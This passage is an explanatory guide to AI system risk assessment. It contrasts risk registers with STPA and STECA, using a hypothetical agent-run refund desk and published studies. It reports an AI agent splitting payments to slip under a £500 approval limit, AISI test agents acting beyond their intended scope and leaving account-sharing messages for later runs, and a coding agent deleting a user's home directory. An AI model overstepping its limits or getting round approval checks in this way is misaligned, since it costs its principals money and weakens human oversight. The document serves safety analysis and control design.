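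No agent escaped from the sandbox or tried to. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. An assessor could have listed "agent escapes from sandbox" in a risk register and rated it low, and what happened would have been consistent with that rating.

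This case is less clear-cut than the chairs. In some runs, an ordinary fault in the set-up led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. A careful assessor of components would also question the open internet access. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident therefore shows the limits of checking only the sandbox, but it also supports a thorough check of each agent's access.

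AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and that it could resume most of the paused tests.

### What the register takes for granted

Relying on a register assumes that the assets can be listed. An office can list a fixed set of laptops and servers if someone updates the list after buying or scrapping one. The refund desk can be listed too, since all six components are in the table. But agents with open internet access can create accounts, files and tools as they work. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. This gave the runs a shared memory that AISI had not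 built and could not have listed beforehand.

The desk's trouble starts with the assumption that every weakness has a location. Some do, such as an unpatched server or a payment tool that takes orders from anyone. But the loss on the chairs arose from a combination of a form, a refund rule and a payment limit, none of which is a weakness by itself. NIST partly addresses such cases. It advises assessors to study how a set of vulnerabilities could work together, and it counts poorly defined business processes as vulnerabilities, but each member of the set must still be a vulnerability. An assessor can record "poorly defined refund process" in the register, but still needs a way to discover the problem.

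NIST's definition of a threat is another obstacle. It covers harm from denial of service, or from someone accessing, disclosing, altering or destroying information without authorisation. At the refund desk, nobody broke in or altered a record, and the shop's own rules authorised all three payments.

Separate scores are sound when failures are unrelated and their costs add up, as with a stolen laptop in one city and a flood in another. At the refund desk, separate scores can mislead badly. Suppose the form leaves out an important fact on 2% of claims and the planning agent splits the payment on 2%, so each problem affects 40 of the day's 2,000 claims. If the problems are unrelated, both occur on 2% of 2% of claims, or less than one a day. But suppose both arise only in orders for several items, of which there are 100 a day. Each then affects 40 of the same 100 orders. Even if the problems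 are unrelated within that group, both occur on 40% of 40%, or 16 orders a day, twenty times as many. If each such order costs the shop £900, it loses £14,400 a day and about £100,000 in a seven-day week, which raises the impact from low to high on the shop's scale.

NIST says that the overall risk is generally no greater than the worst single impact, but warns that it may be greater when several risks occur together or one occurs repeatedly. It also asks assessors to consider whether one risk makes another more likely, though they can do that only for risks they have already identified.

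### When the system moves and safeguards meet

A register describes the system as it was on the day someone filled it in. That is enough if people make every change deliberately and review the register each time. NIST says any assessment is valid only for a limited time and wants organisations to keep reassessing. Burnap considers an annual review too slow for organisations that keep connecting new devices. The refund desk retrains every week, and its memory changes with every claim.

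The risk can also grow while the safeguards stay the same. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

The register also lists each safeguard as reducing the risk in its own row. This works when safeguards are independent, like a door lock and an encrypted disk, since a thief who picks the lock still cannot read the data. But several of the desk's safeguards affect one another. The short form reduces reading errors, but it also leaves out the fact the planning agent needed. The approver reads the full letter, but only for a payment above the limit, so splitting a payment disables both safeguards. Retraining only on approved claims keeps out forged examples, but the training data then includes the desk's own mistakes.

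People also adjust to safeguards. NIST describes how attackers respond to a new safeguard by changing their target, timing or method. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI regulation. In Paz's scenario, a regulator imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems that decide on matters such as jobs or credit. Companies respond by dividing each decision among several models and human reviewers, so that every part falls below the high-risk threshold. Auditors check each part for bias separately and miss the discrimination that the parts produce together. The refund desk's planning agent got round the £500 limit in much the same way, although nobody intended it to.

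Paz's conclusion that no refinement of risk assessment can make it adequate for complex systems is stronger than the argument supports. The scenario is an illustration, and although Paz says the pattern recurs, the paper documents no actual case. The regulator might also solve the problem by applying its threshold to the whole decision, because companies would then gain nothing by dividing it.

### Component-driven and system-driven assessment

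The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes component-driven from system-driven assessment. A component-driven assessment works up from individual hardware, software, data and staff, considering the threats to each and its vulnerabilities. A system-driven assessment starts with the purpose of the whole system, including what it must never do, and works down to the parts and their interactions. The table paraphrases the NCSC's advice on where each is useful, as reproduced by Burnap.

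| Approach | Good for |
|---|---|
| Component-driven | Risks to individual technical components; simpler systems whose connections people understand well; systems whose physical function the people involved have already agreed |
| System-driven | Security breaches that emerge from the interaction of many parts; breaches with no single point of failure; setting security requirements before anyone has fixed the design; bringing together different views of what the system should and should not do |

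Burnap's list of component-driven methods includes NIST's guide, ISO/IEC 27005 and FAIR, which expresses risk as financial loss. The system-driven methods include STAMP, the accident model behind STPA.

Burnap considers the system-driven approach necessary only where there is real complexity. It can take a lot of staff time because the assessor has to find and consult the people who know each part, and a simple office network does not justify that effort. But UKAuthority's *NCSC updates cyber risk management guidance* reports that the NCSC's basic method, which resembles the component-driven approaches, is not suitable for complex scenarios.

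The NCSC considers both perspectives important for effective risk management. One reason is that they serve different people. The engineer who runs the shop's payment tool needs to know how it could fail, while the finance director needs to know how the shop could end up paying too much. Burnap warns that senior managers may overlook a component that is the biggest risk for the staff who depend on it. The two assessments can also correct each other. In this case, the risk becomes clear only when someone combines the engineer's knowledge that the limit applies to single payments with the director's knowledge that the shop cares about the order total.

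### How NIST is extending its frameworks to AI

NIST has two projects under way that apply its existing frameworks to AI. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the Cybersecurity Framework. The preliminary draft of 16 December 2025 has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

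In the other project, NIST adapts safeguards from SP 800-53 into sets, called overlays, for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old wording, so it helps to search for the guidance under both names.

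NIST's multi-agent overlay is the closest match to the refund desk, but in October 2026 it was still a plan, so the shop could not yet use it as a checklist. By then, NIST had released a concept paper for the project and, in January, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

Even a finished overlay might not cover the chair example. NIST says the overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. At the refund desk, nobody leaked or altered the customer's letter, and it remained available. An assessor could argue that a form that omits the replacements lacks integrity, but would first have to know that the omission mattered.

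### What a list does well

Despite these gaps, the shop should keep its register. Some of the damage that agents do happens because someone gave them more access than the job required. The Codex helper that deleted most of a user's home directory had full access to the file system. AISI's agents had access to the open internet when they needed it only to fetch tools. Someone who checks what each component on a list can reach has a good chance of noticing such access, and can remove it without a theory of how the components interact.

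Ordinary weaknesses also remain common. Burnap cites a common estimate that about one in three cyber breaches exploits a vulnerability that already had a patch. After its incident, AISI advised organisations to get the basics of cyber security right and to be careful with code from outside. It noted that the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly called for action in this area.

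A system-driven assessment needs an inventory too, because assessors have to know which components exist before they can work out how those components affect one another. The frameworks also cover more than technical parts. "Govern" is one of the six functions in NIST's framework, and NIST's guide lists poor communication and inconsistent priorities among an organisation's vulnerabilities. NIST adds that the most effective remedy is sometimes to redesign the business process so that work can continue when an information system is compromised.

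People therefore miss interactions partly because of how they use these frameworks. Burnap warns that organisations that assess risk mainly to show compliance may tick boxes and gain a false sense of security. An assessor who followed all of NIST's cautions would come close to analysing the whole system. But the guide is flexible and the cautions are only advice, so an assessor can fill in a tidy register without acting on them.

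### Choosing one approach or both

To test whether the list is enough, the assessor takes each loss the organisation could not tolerate and tries to describe how it could happen while every row of the register remains true. If nobody who knows the system can do this, and people review the register whenever the system changes, the component-driven assessment will probably suffice. If someone can, the organisation needs both kinds of assessment. A refund desk clerk who handles replacements might think of the chairs example in a few minutes.

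The test can give false reassurance, because the people applying it may miss a real scenario. So even when nobody can think of one, two features of a system should count in favour of using both approaches. One is a component that learns or stores memories between reviews. The other is a component whose output determines whether a safeguard elsewhere is triggered. For example, the planning agent's orders determine whether the approver sees a claim.

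One report can cover both. NIST warns that an assessment's starting point can bias its results, and suggests adding a second starting point, such as harmful consequences as well as threats. In *CISAF*, Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski (2025) show how to enter the results of such an analysis in NIST's template. They designed the method for research computing networks, whose small teams lack the resources for an elaborate analysis, and demonstrated it on SPHERE, a network where researchers run experiments on machines they fully control.

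The team starts with its mission and lists the losses it could not accept, in order of priority. SPHERE's list begins with leaked experimental data, because nobody can undo a leak, and ends with misuse of the machines, such as cryptocurrency mining. The team then identifies the hazards that could lead to each loss, traces the steps an attacker would take to create them, and notes the safeguards along each path. It records each path as a row in NIST's template.

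In one such row, a user breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the server that allocates SPHERE's resources. Liang and colleagues rated an attempt as moderately likely and success as unlikely, so the overall likelihood was low. They rated the impact as very high because control of that server could cause all five listed losses. The resulting risk was moderate.

Part of the work can be automated, but the results need checking. Liang and colleagues used a language model to assess which attack techniques the existing safeguards would stop. The model marked 226 entries as exposed, but a human reviewer, one of the paper's authors, judged that 124 of them were protected. The reviewer changed only 5 of the 222 entries that the model marked as protected. Most of the model's mistakes were therefore false alarms, which waste time but do not hide a danger.

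CISAF would still miss the chairs, because Liang and colleagues define a hazard as a set of actions by an attacker. The shop would have to drop the requirement for an attacker and use the version of NIST's template for events without one. The table shows SPHERE's row next to one for the refund desk, which uses an invented figure of 16 overpaid orders a day.

| Entry | SPHERE | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
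| Loss | All five losses, from leaked data to misuse of machines | The shop pays money it does not owe |
| Hazard | An attacker controls the operations server | Payments go out without anyone comparing their total with what the shop owes |
| Path | A user breaks out of a virtual machine and moves to the server | The form omits replacements, and the planning agent orders one payment per item |
| Safeguards on the path | Isolation of virtual machines; secure login to the server | £500 limit, which applies only to single payments |
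| Overall likelihood | Low | Very high |
| Impact | Very high | High, at about £100,000 a week |
| Risk | Moderate | High |

The shop's register now has a seventh row, the only one rated high. The obvious safeguard is to apply the £500 limit to the whole order. Before adopting it, the assessor should check how it would affect the other six rows. It could send the approver up to 100 more letters a day, and the low rating in the approver's row depends on the approver reading each letter in full.

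## Define the losses and map who controls what

The shop now knows how it overpaid for the chairs, but only because somebody thought of that case. STPA gives it a way to look for others. The shop first lists the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints the system must satisfy. It then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information they use. In the remaining steps, it searches this map for dangerous actions and their causes, so it will probably overlook anything the map leaves out.

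### Name the losses

Leveson and Thomas begin with people. The assessor lists everyone with a stake in the system, asks what each of them values, and turns each value into a loss. The shop values its money, and its customers value their refunds and their privacy. That gives the refund desk three losses:

- L1: The shop pays money it does not owe.
- L2: A customer does not get money the shop owes.
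- L3: A customer's personal details reach someone with no right to them.

The listed losses do not mention components or causes, because the assessor does not yet know where problems will arise. The assessor should also write down what the list leaves out. This list leaves out delay, so a correct refund that arrives a week late does not count as a loss. Without a note, a later reader could not tell whether anyone had considered delay.

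The assessment depends on whose losses are listed. The shop's risk register rated each event by its cost to the shop, so wrongly refusing a £120 claim counted as saving £120. L2 corrects this by including the customer's loss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, took a narrower view, studying how a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most advanced models, might lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. Their six losses, which include lost revenue and lost control of the company's own code, all belong to the developer. They accept that this seems to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too vague to act on. That is a fair reason to keep two lists, but it would not justify ranking dangers by the company's list alone, and they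 do not attempt a ranking.

Outsiders can identify losses that an organisation might overlook. For example, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) analyses Avola, a program that applies welfare law to help a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. One loss the paper lists is a citizen's inability to contest a wrong decision.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm, especially when it is less clear-cut than an aircraft crash. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) listed loss of creativity and loss of diversity for image generators that artists use to draft storyboards. A developer might contest both. The paper suggests starting from published lists of harms, industry regulations and consultation with the people affected.

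### Draw the boundary wide enough to include retraining

Before naming hazards, the assessor has to decide what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts its designers have some control over. That puts the refund desk's form, rules and payment limit inside the boundary and the customer's honesty outside it. The courier's replacement records are a borderline case because the courier keeps them, but the shop could demand access in its contract. The assessor should therefore treat that access as part of the system.

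The boundary should include the retraining process, which produces a new version of the planning agent's model each week. Retraining uses the desk's own approvals, so each version is trained on the previous version's mistakes. A boundary drawn around the model alone, because that is where the learning happens, would show forms and precedents going in and payment orders coming out, but not where the new versions come from.

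At the hypothetical rate of 16 overpaid orders a day, 112 overpaid examples would enter the training data each week. If an engineer then tested the new version against approved claims, it would score higher the more closely it reproduced the mistake, and the engineer could not find the reason by looking only inside the narrow boundary.

Rismani and colleagues reached a similar view from three cases: the storyboard tools, a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, and one that sets insulin doses. They drew boundaries around the work of developing and using each system, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns from them. "Use of the image generator" was too broad a boundary to show which hazards were controllable, so they narrowed it to making and publishing a particular image. They did not run a model-only analysis for comparison,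 so the cases illustrate the advantage of this approach but don't show how large it is.

The boundary also determines which period of the system's life the assessment covers. Barrett and colleagues considered only the operating phase and left systems that modify their own training for later work. An assessor who copied that scope for the refund desk would again leave out the retraining loop.

### Turn losses into hazards and constraints

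A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its operators want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas point out that "an aircraft is in flight" fails this test because aircraft are meant to fly. "The desk pays refunds without human approval" also fails, because it describes most of the desk's ordinary work. The assessor negates each hazard to get a constraint.

| Hazard | Leads to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
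| H1: Payments go out on an order without anyone having compared their total with what the shop owes | L1 | C1: The desk compares the total with what the shop owes before it pays |
| H2: A customer cannot get a refusal or an underpayment reviewed | L2 | C2: Someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it on request |
| H3: The desk relies on past decisions that nobody has checked | L1, L2 | C3: Only checked decisions guide later ones |
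| H4: Personal details are open to a person or component that does not need them | L3 | C4: Each person and component can see only the details its work requires |

Further constraints cover what happens if prevention fails. For H1, the shop might require the desk to find any unchecked payments before the week's retraining begins.

A constraint should not prescribe a particular solution. The shop's obvious remedy for the chairs was to apply the £500 limit to the whole order, but that is not enough to satisfy C1. Suppose a customer bought two lamps at £200 each and the courier has already replaced one. The desk pays £400 when it owes £200. The total is below the limit, so the payments go out without anyone comparing them with the debt.

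### Map the control structure

A control structure consists of loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, takes control actions to steer a process and receives feedback on what the process is doing. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. This is a mental model in a person, while in software it may be a few stored values, such as the one that wrongly indicated that the Mars Polar Lander had landed.

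The assessor uses a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The refund desk's planning agent has to order no more than the shop owes, so it needs feedback on what the courier has replaced, but it gets none.

It isn't always obvious who controls whom. Control involves pursuing a goal and usually some authority to supervise or intervene. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it, so the declaration counts as feedback. A customer's claim is also feedback, because it prompts the desk to act without directing what it does. Beginners needn't worry much about borderline cases, because a later step of STPA examines faulty feedback as well as faulty actions.

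The table sets out the refund desk's control structure, with the broadest authority at the top.

| Controller | Process it steers | Control actions | Feedback it gets | Its model of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and designers | The whole desk | Set the refund rules, the £500 limit and the form | Daily totals of claims and payments | Small payments carry little risk |
| Retraining process | Planning agent | Replace the agent's model each week | Claims the desk approved | An approved claim was a correct one |
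| Approver | Payments above £500 | Approve or refuse | The customer's full letter | A large refund arrives as one payment |
| Planning agent | Payment tool | Order a payment or refuse the claim | The reading agent's form; precedents from memory | The form holds every fact that affects the amount |
| Payment tool | Money leaving the shop's account | Send a payment or hold it for approval | The amount of each payment; the approver's answer | Each payment stands alone |

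The reading agent and the shared memory have no rows because they supply information but do not decide claims. The managers and designers were not among the desk's original six components, but they set the three things that combined to cause the loss on the chairs.

The assessor next looks for the controller that enforces each constraint. C1 has none, since the approver never sees a split payment. C2 has none either, and refused claims leave almost no trace because the approver sees only proposed payments, the retraining process gets only approved claims, and the managers see only totals. If the planning agent began refusing valid claims, the managers might notice only that total refunds had fallen. The shop has not assigned anyone to remove bad precedents from memory (C3) or to decide which customer details the memory keeps (C4).

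### Show components that both steer and are steered

The planning agent appears in the table as both a process and a controller, which is normal. An aircraft's automation, for example, takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes. In Carlucci and colleagues' STPA map, engineers control the coding agent, which in turn controls the company's code. The assessor puts such a component on the map once, with control actions arriving from above and leaving below.

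The map is harder to draw when a component's role changes. Rismani and colleagues' sepsis system was designed to advise doctors, who make the final decision. If a hospital required doctors to act on its alarms, the system would in effect control them. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend treating control as dependent on context.

The refund desk needs two versions of its map because the planning agent's order is final below £500, but the approver can overrule it above that amount. The assessor should also mark that the size of a single payment determines which version applies, and that the planning agent sets that size.

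### Choose how much detail to include

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail later. Two or three pilots can start as one box, "flight crew", and the assessor can leave out the switches and radio links that carry a command until they matter. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards usually contains needless detail.

Broad boxes can hide problems. Carlucci and colleagues drew one map of their AI developer with 15 active controllers and another with three. On the smaller map, a single box called "Safety and Security Oversight" stands for several functions, so a missed handover between two teams inside it would not appear. At the refund desk, a box called "refund decision" that contained both the planning agent and the approver would hide the problem with the chairs. A sensible rule is to split a box whenever its members might have different information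 about the same case.

Assessors will still draw different maps of the same system. Carlucci and colleagues consider this normal for such methods and present their own results as one defensible version. If assessors record the reasons for each choice, others can at least challenge it.

### When the assessor has only documents

An outside assessor often cannot interview staff, and a system still being planned cannot be observed. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from Fleming's doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), derives the control structure from a written description of how people intend to run the system.

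*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains the procedure. For each passage, the assessor asks who or what it describes and whether that thing is a controller, a controlled process, a source of feedback or a means of carrying out an action. The assessor records the reason for each answer and joins the answers into control loops. The assessor then checks that every constraint has someone responsible for it who has no conflicting goal, that every loop is complete, and that controllers sharing a process cannot give it inconsistent orders.

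Fleming and Leveson applied this to a US plan for aircraft to follow agreed paths through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each one on its path. These duties conflict when an aircraft has left its path and another is in the way, because ordering the first one back could bring the two together. Fleming and Leveson proposed a rule that separation always comes first. An earlier analysis of the plan had given "human error" as the cause of a related hazard, which is little help to a designer. The comparison favours STECA, but STECA's developers did the comparison themselves and published only a sample of the results.

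Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to a generic frontier AI developer. No such company publishes a complete description of how it governs its internal agents, so they compiled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws in California and the European Union. For each part of each control loop, they recorded whether it was explicit, implied or missing in these sources.

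The resulting model had 21 rows, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Some concerned whether a safeguard was adequate, such as whether a 30-minute wait for human review is short enough given how fast agents act. The public material described monitoring and code review fairly fully, but was much thinner on who sets policy. Four actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
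- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of the model if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Similarly, the sources described several safeguards, such as the sandboxes and the lists of permitted commands, but did not identify anyone who writes and updates the rules behind them.

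Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named official has authority to widen deployment, but no one is named to narrow it. A senior safety officer may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Their table makes this finding less clear-cut, because it also lists restricting the scope of deployment among that officer's decisions. The clear gap is that no one is named to pause or restrict a model already in use.

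Carlucci and colleagues stress that a gap in the public record may not exist in practice. A company may have given someone the job without saying so publicly, and the generic developer does not describe any one company. Each gap is best treated as a question for a real developer. The case for expecting an answer is strongest where the law requires the action, as California law does for risk assessment and incident reporting.

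An assessor with fuller access can follow STECA with STPA and then the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), as Carlucci and colleagues suggest. In their study, STPA revealed interventions that could come too late, and FRAM revealed ways that safeguards could weaken through ordinary use.

### Common errors

Assessors used to older methods often record a component's fault as a hazard. For example, "the reading agent leaves out a replacement" is one cause of H1. An assessor who recorded it as the hazard might correct the form and stop there, missing other ways to reach the same state, such as a customer sending two claims on one order a day apart. Assessors also run into trouble when they use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. If they write "the desk makes an unsafe payment", they still have to work out what "unsafe" means.

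Missing feedback is easy to overlook because the work carries on without it. In the Dutch city, complaints about Avola go to the responsible caseworker. The city gave no error rate in its assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, saying that errors were too marginal to quantify. De Troya and colleagues therefore thought staff might settle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern that the developer should correct, but they did not establish that this happens. At the refund desk, the corresponding feedback would be complaints about refused claims, which currently reach nobody listed in the table.

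Assessors also leave people off the map, especially when they work from documents about software. De Troya and colleagues drew a first map largely from the city's public register of algorithms, then asked six people to correct it. City staff added the politicians who commission the tool and rely on its risk assessments. Campaigners for digital rights and open government added other routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the courts. Staff from the ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, added counsellors and youth support organisations. Each group added what it knew from its own work, so an assessor who consulted only one would have missed what the others knew. No benefit applicants or Avola developers took part, and they might have added more.

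The last error is to map the official procedure instead of what people do. According to the register, Avola only advises and the caseworker decides. One of the campaigners replied that the register could not show the conditions caseworkers work under. Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing. If so, agreeing is easier, and they have less control than the register suggests.

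The refund desk's procedure requires the approver to read the customer's full letter. The assessor should sit with the approver on a busy day and see whether that happens. If the approver reads only the reading agent's form when the queue is long, the map should show the form as the approver's feedback on those days. On those days, even a single payment of £1,350 for the chairs would go through.

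## Find unsafe actions and explain how they could happen

The map of the refund desk shows which actions each controller can take. In step three of STPA, the assessor works out when each action would be dangerous. In step four, the assessor looks for reasons a controller might take a dangerous action and for ways a correct action could still end badly.

### When an ordinary action becomes unsafe

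An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which they illustrate with an aircraft's brake computer. The computer may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Braking with too little force is the same type as braking during take-off, because in both cases the command itself is wrong.

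The table applies the four types of unsafe action to the planning agent's order to pay a claim. In the last column, H1 means payments whose total nobody has compared with what the shop owes, and H2 means refusals or underpayments that a customer cannot get reviewed.

| Type | The planning agent... | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | does not order a payment that the shop owes, and nobody can review the refusal | H2 |
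| Given | orders a payment for an item that the courier has already replaced | H1 |
| Given | orders a payment that the payment tool has already sent | H1 |
| Too early or out of order | orders a payment before the courier has reported whether a replacement is on its way | H1 |
| Too late | orders a payment after the customer has given up waiting and claimed again, so the desk pays both claims | H1 |
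| Stopped too soon | stops after paying for one of two items that the shop owes for, and nobody can review the underpayment | H2 |
| Continued too long | keeps ordering payments on an order after the shop has paid all it owes | H1 |

Each entry names a controller, a type, an action, a context and a hazard. Whether the action is unsafe depends mostly on the context. For example, "the planning agent orders a payment" describes the desk's normal business, and the action becomes unsafe only when the courier has been replaced.

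A late refund can lead the shop to pay twice, even though delay is not unsafe in itself. An assessor could easily miss this "too late" entry because the shop did not list delay as a loss.

The last two entries need some interpretation because Leveson and Thomas apply the duration type only to actions that continue for a time, such as braking, and a single payment is over at once. But paying off an order for several items takes time, and the planning agent can stop too early or continue too long. Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column empty in their table of seven control actions at an AI developer. One of the seven, changing an agent's permissions, arguably has a duration, since an agent can keep its access after it has finished the task. They still caught that problem because they recorded it as a change made too late. The types are prompts for finding problems, so it matters little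 which type leads the assessor to one.

Leveson and Thomas would list paying for a replaced item as an unsafe action even when the item costs more than £500 and the approver will read the letter. A safeguard may not work in the worst case, and engineers would want to prevent the unsafe action even if it did. This rule is important at the refund desk because the planning agent can divide a payment in a way that keeps the approver from seeing it.

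The assessor checks people's actions against the same four types. For example, "The designers issue a form with no field for replacements" is an unsafe control action, and it later becomes a cause of the planning agent's mistake. Rismani and colleagues found that step three needed little change for AI systems, but that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on people and organisations than on technical timing. In their sepsis case, a team preparing the training data could choose measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on those measurements would learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion, so it would be of little use for early warning.

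The desk's map contains ten control actions, from setting the form to sending a payment, so applying the four types to each action gives 40 questions. Checking every group of two or more of the six components, with three possible conditions for each component, would have meant 4,077 cases. The assessor avoids this work by asking only about actions that steer something and contexts that lead to a listed hazard. This shortcut works only if the map and the list of hazards are sound.

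### Four places to look for causes

Assessors used to carry out step four by working around a diagram of the control loop marked with things that could go wrong. Some users complained that this felt ad hoc. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a stricter procedure that sorts scenarios by where the loop goes wrong. The table applies this procedure to a case in which a customer receives money for a chair that the courier has already replaced. The short names are for convenience.

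| Where the loop goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Bad decision: the controller has correct information but gives an unsafe order | The form shows the replacement, and the planning agent orders a refund anyway |
| Bad information: the controller's feedback is wrong, missing or late | The form does not show the replacement |
| Bad delivery: the controller gives the right order, but it does not arrive intact | The planning agent refuses the claim, and the payment tool records this as an approval |
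| Bad response: the right order arrives, but the process does not behave as expected | The payment tool cancels the refund, but the bank has already sent the money |

The last two involve no unsafe control action at all, so an assessor who stopped after step three would miss them.

To explain a bad decision, the assessor assumes that the controller received correct information but still gave an unsafe order, and asks why. Thomas requires the assessor to consider causes both with and without a failure. The quick way to find them is to ask people who know the system. On one project, experts took less than 15 minutes to suggest several causes without a failure, such as a controller designed to fall back on a default and ignore some of its inputs. The slower way is to go through a standard model of a controller: its responsibilities, how it interprets what it receives, its process model, its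 decision rule, its current mode, and any other input that conflicts with the correct one.

Thomas demonstrates this on the Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe action is to shut off the engines while the lander is in the air. Asking why the software would do this when the touchdown sensors correctly indicate that the lander is still in the air suggests a requirement that the software must never shut off the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement, and a momentary signal from the unfolding legs was enough to make the lander crash. According to Thomas, the project's safety assessment overlooked the gap because it relied on methods that look for failures. Because Thomas already knew how the mission had ended, the example shows that the procedure can lead to the missing requirement, but not that an assessor would have found it before launch.

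In this procedure, the assessor also proposes a broad solution for each broad scenario before going into detail. The solution can be new feedback, a new controller or a rule about how an existing controller must behave. Thomas reports that the procedure often uncovers unknown flaws but takes longer to teach.

### A double payment that starts with a fault

The first of two scenarios for the refund desk involves a component failure. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the planning agent correctly orders a refund of £120. The payment tool sends the money, but a fault in its network connection loses the confirmation. The planning agent can't tell that the payment went through, so after a minute it orders the payment again. The payment tool treats each payment independently, and £120 is well below the approval limit, so it sends the money a second time and the customer receives £240 in total.

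This is a case of bad information, and only the connection is faulty. Ordering again is sensible because some payments do fail, and those customers would otherwise get nothing.

The shop could buy a more reliable connection, but no connection is perfect. It could forbid the planning agent to repeat an order, but this would shift the loss to customers whose payments had failed. A better solution is to make repetition harmless:

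*The payment tool must send no more than one refund for each item on an order, however many times the planning agent orders it.*

The tool can identify a repeat by the order and item numbers in the shop's sales records. The planning agent should not supply its own reference, because it might generate a new one on the second attempt.

To test the requirement, an engineer cuts the connection just after a payment leaves, lets the planning agent order again, and counts the payments. The engineer then repeats the test, this time cutting the connection just before the payment leaves. Each test should produce exactly one payment. The second test is needed because a tool that never paid anybody after a lost connection would pass the first.

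### An overpayment without a fault

In the other scenario, the shop refunds £900 too much for the scratched chairs. The form has no field for the two replacements, so the planning agent's process model shows that the shop still owes for three chairs. Bad information is again the cause, but every part worked as intended, so there is no faulty part to repair.

An engineer might propose the requirement that the form must have a field for replacements. That is easy to test but too narrow. The next missing fact could be an earlier refund or a discount, and the shop would overpay again with a form that met its specification. The assessor does better to start from the constraint that the desk must compare the total with what the shop owes before it pays. On the map, no controller was responsible for this. The requirement should therefore name one and give it the information it needs:

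*The payment tool must hold any payment that would take the total paid on an order above what the shop owes, as calculated from the shop's sales records and the courier's replacement records.*

| Test order | Shop owes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Three damaged chairs at £450, two replaced | £450 | One payment goes out; the tool holds two |
| Two damaged lamps at £200, one replaced | £200 | One payment goes out; the tool holds one |
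| Three damaged chairs at £450, none replaced | £1,350 | All three payments go out |
| Three damaged chairs at £450, courier's records unavailable | Unknown | The tool holds all three |

The third row rules out a tool that passes the first two tests by never sending more than one payment on an order. The fourth covers the planning agent paying too early. The lamps are included because a £500 limit on the whole order would not have caught them.

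This requirement would also stop the double payment for the kettle, since the second £120 would take the total above what the shop owes. Requirements on outcomes often cover scenarios that nobody wrote down. The narrower requirement is still worth keeping, because it would work even if the courier's records were wrong.

Holding payments creates a new control action, because somebody now has to release them. The assessor adds this action to the map and checks it against the four types of unsafe action. For example, if nobody releases a payment that the shop owes, the check meant to prevent overpayment causes an underpayment.

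### What fault trees and FMEA would find

Engineers had other ways to look for causes long before STPA. Two of the best known are fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Rismani and colleagues report that early uses of these methods included military technology and the Apollo programme.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as "the shop pays more than it owes", and works down to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with an OR where any one is enough and an AND where all are needed. The shop pays twice if the confirmation gets lost and the planning agent orders again. If the confirmation gets lost on one payment in 1,000 and the agent orders again half the time that happens, the shop pays twice on one payment in 2,000. At one payment per claim, that is about once a day.

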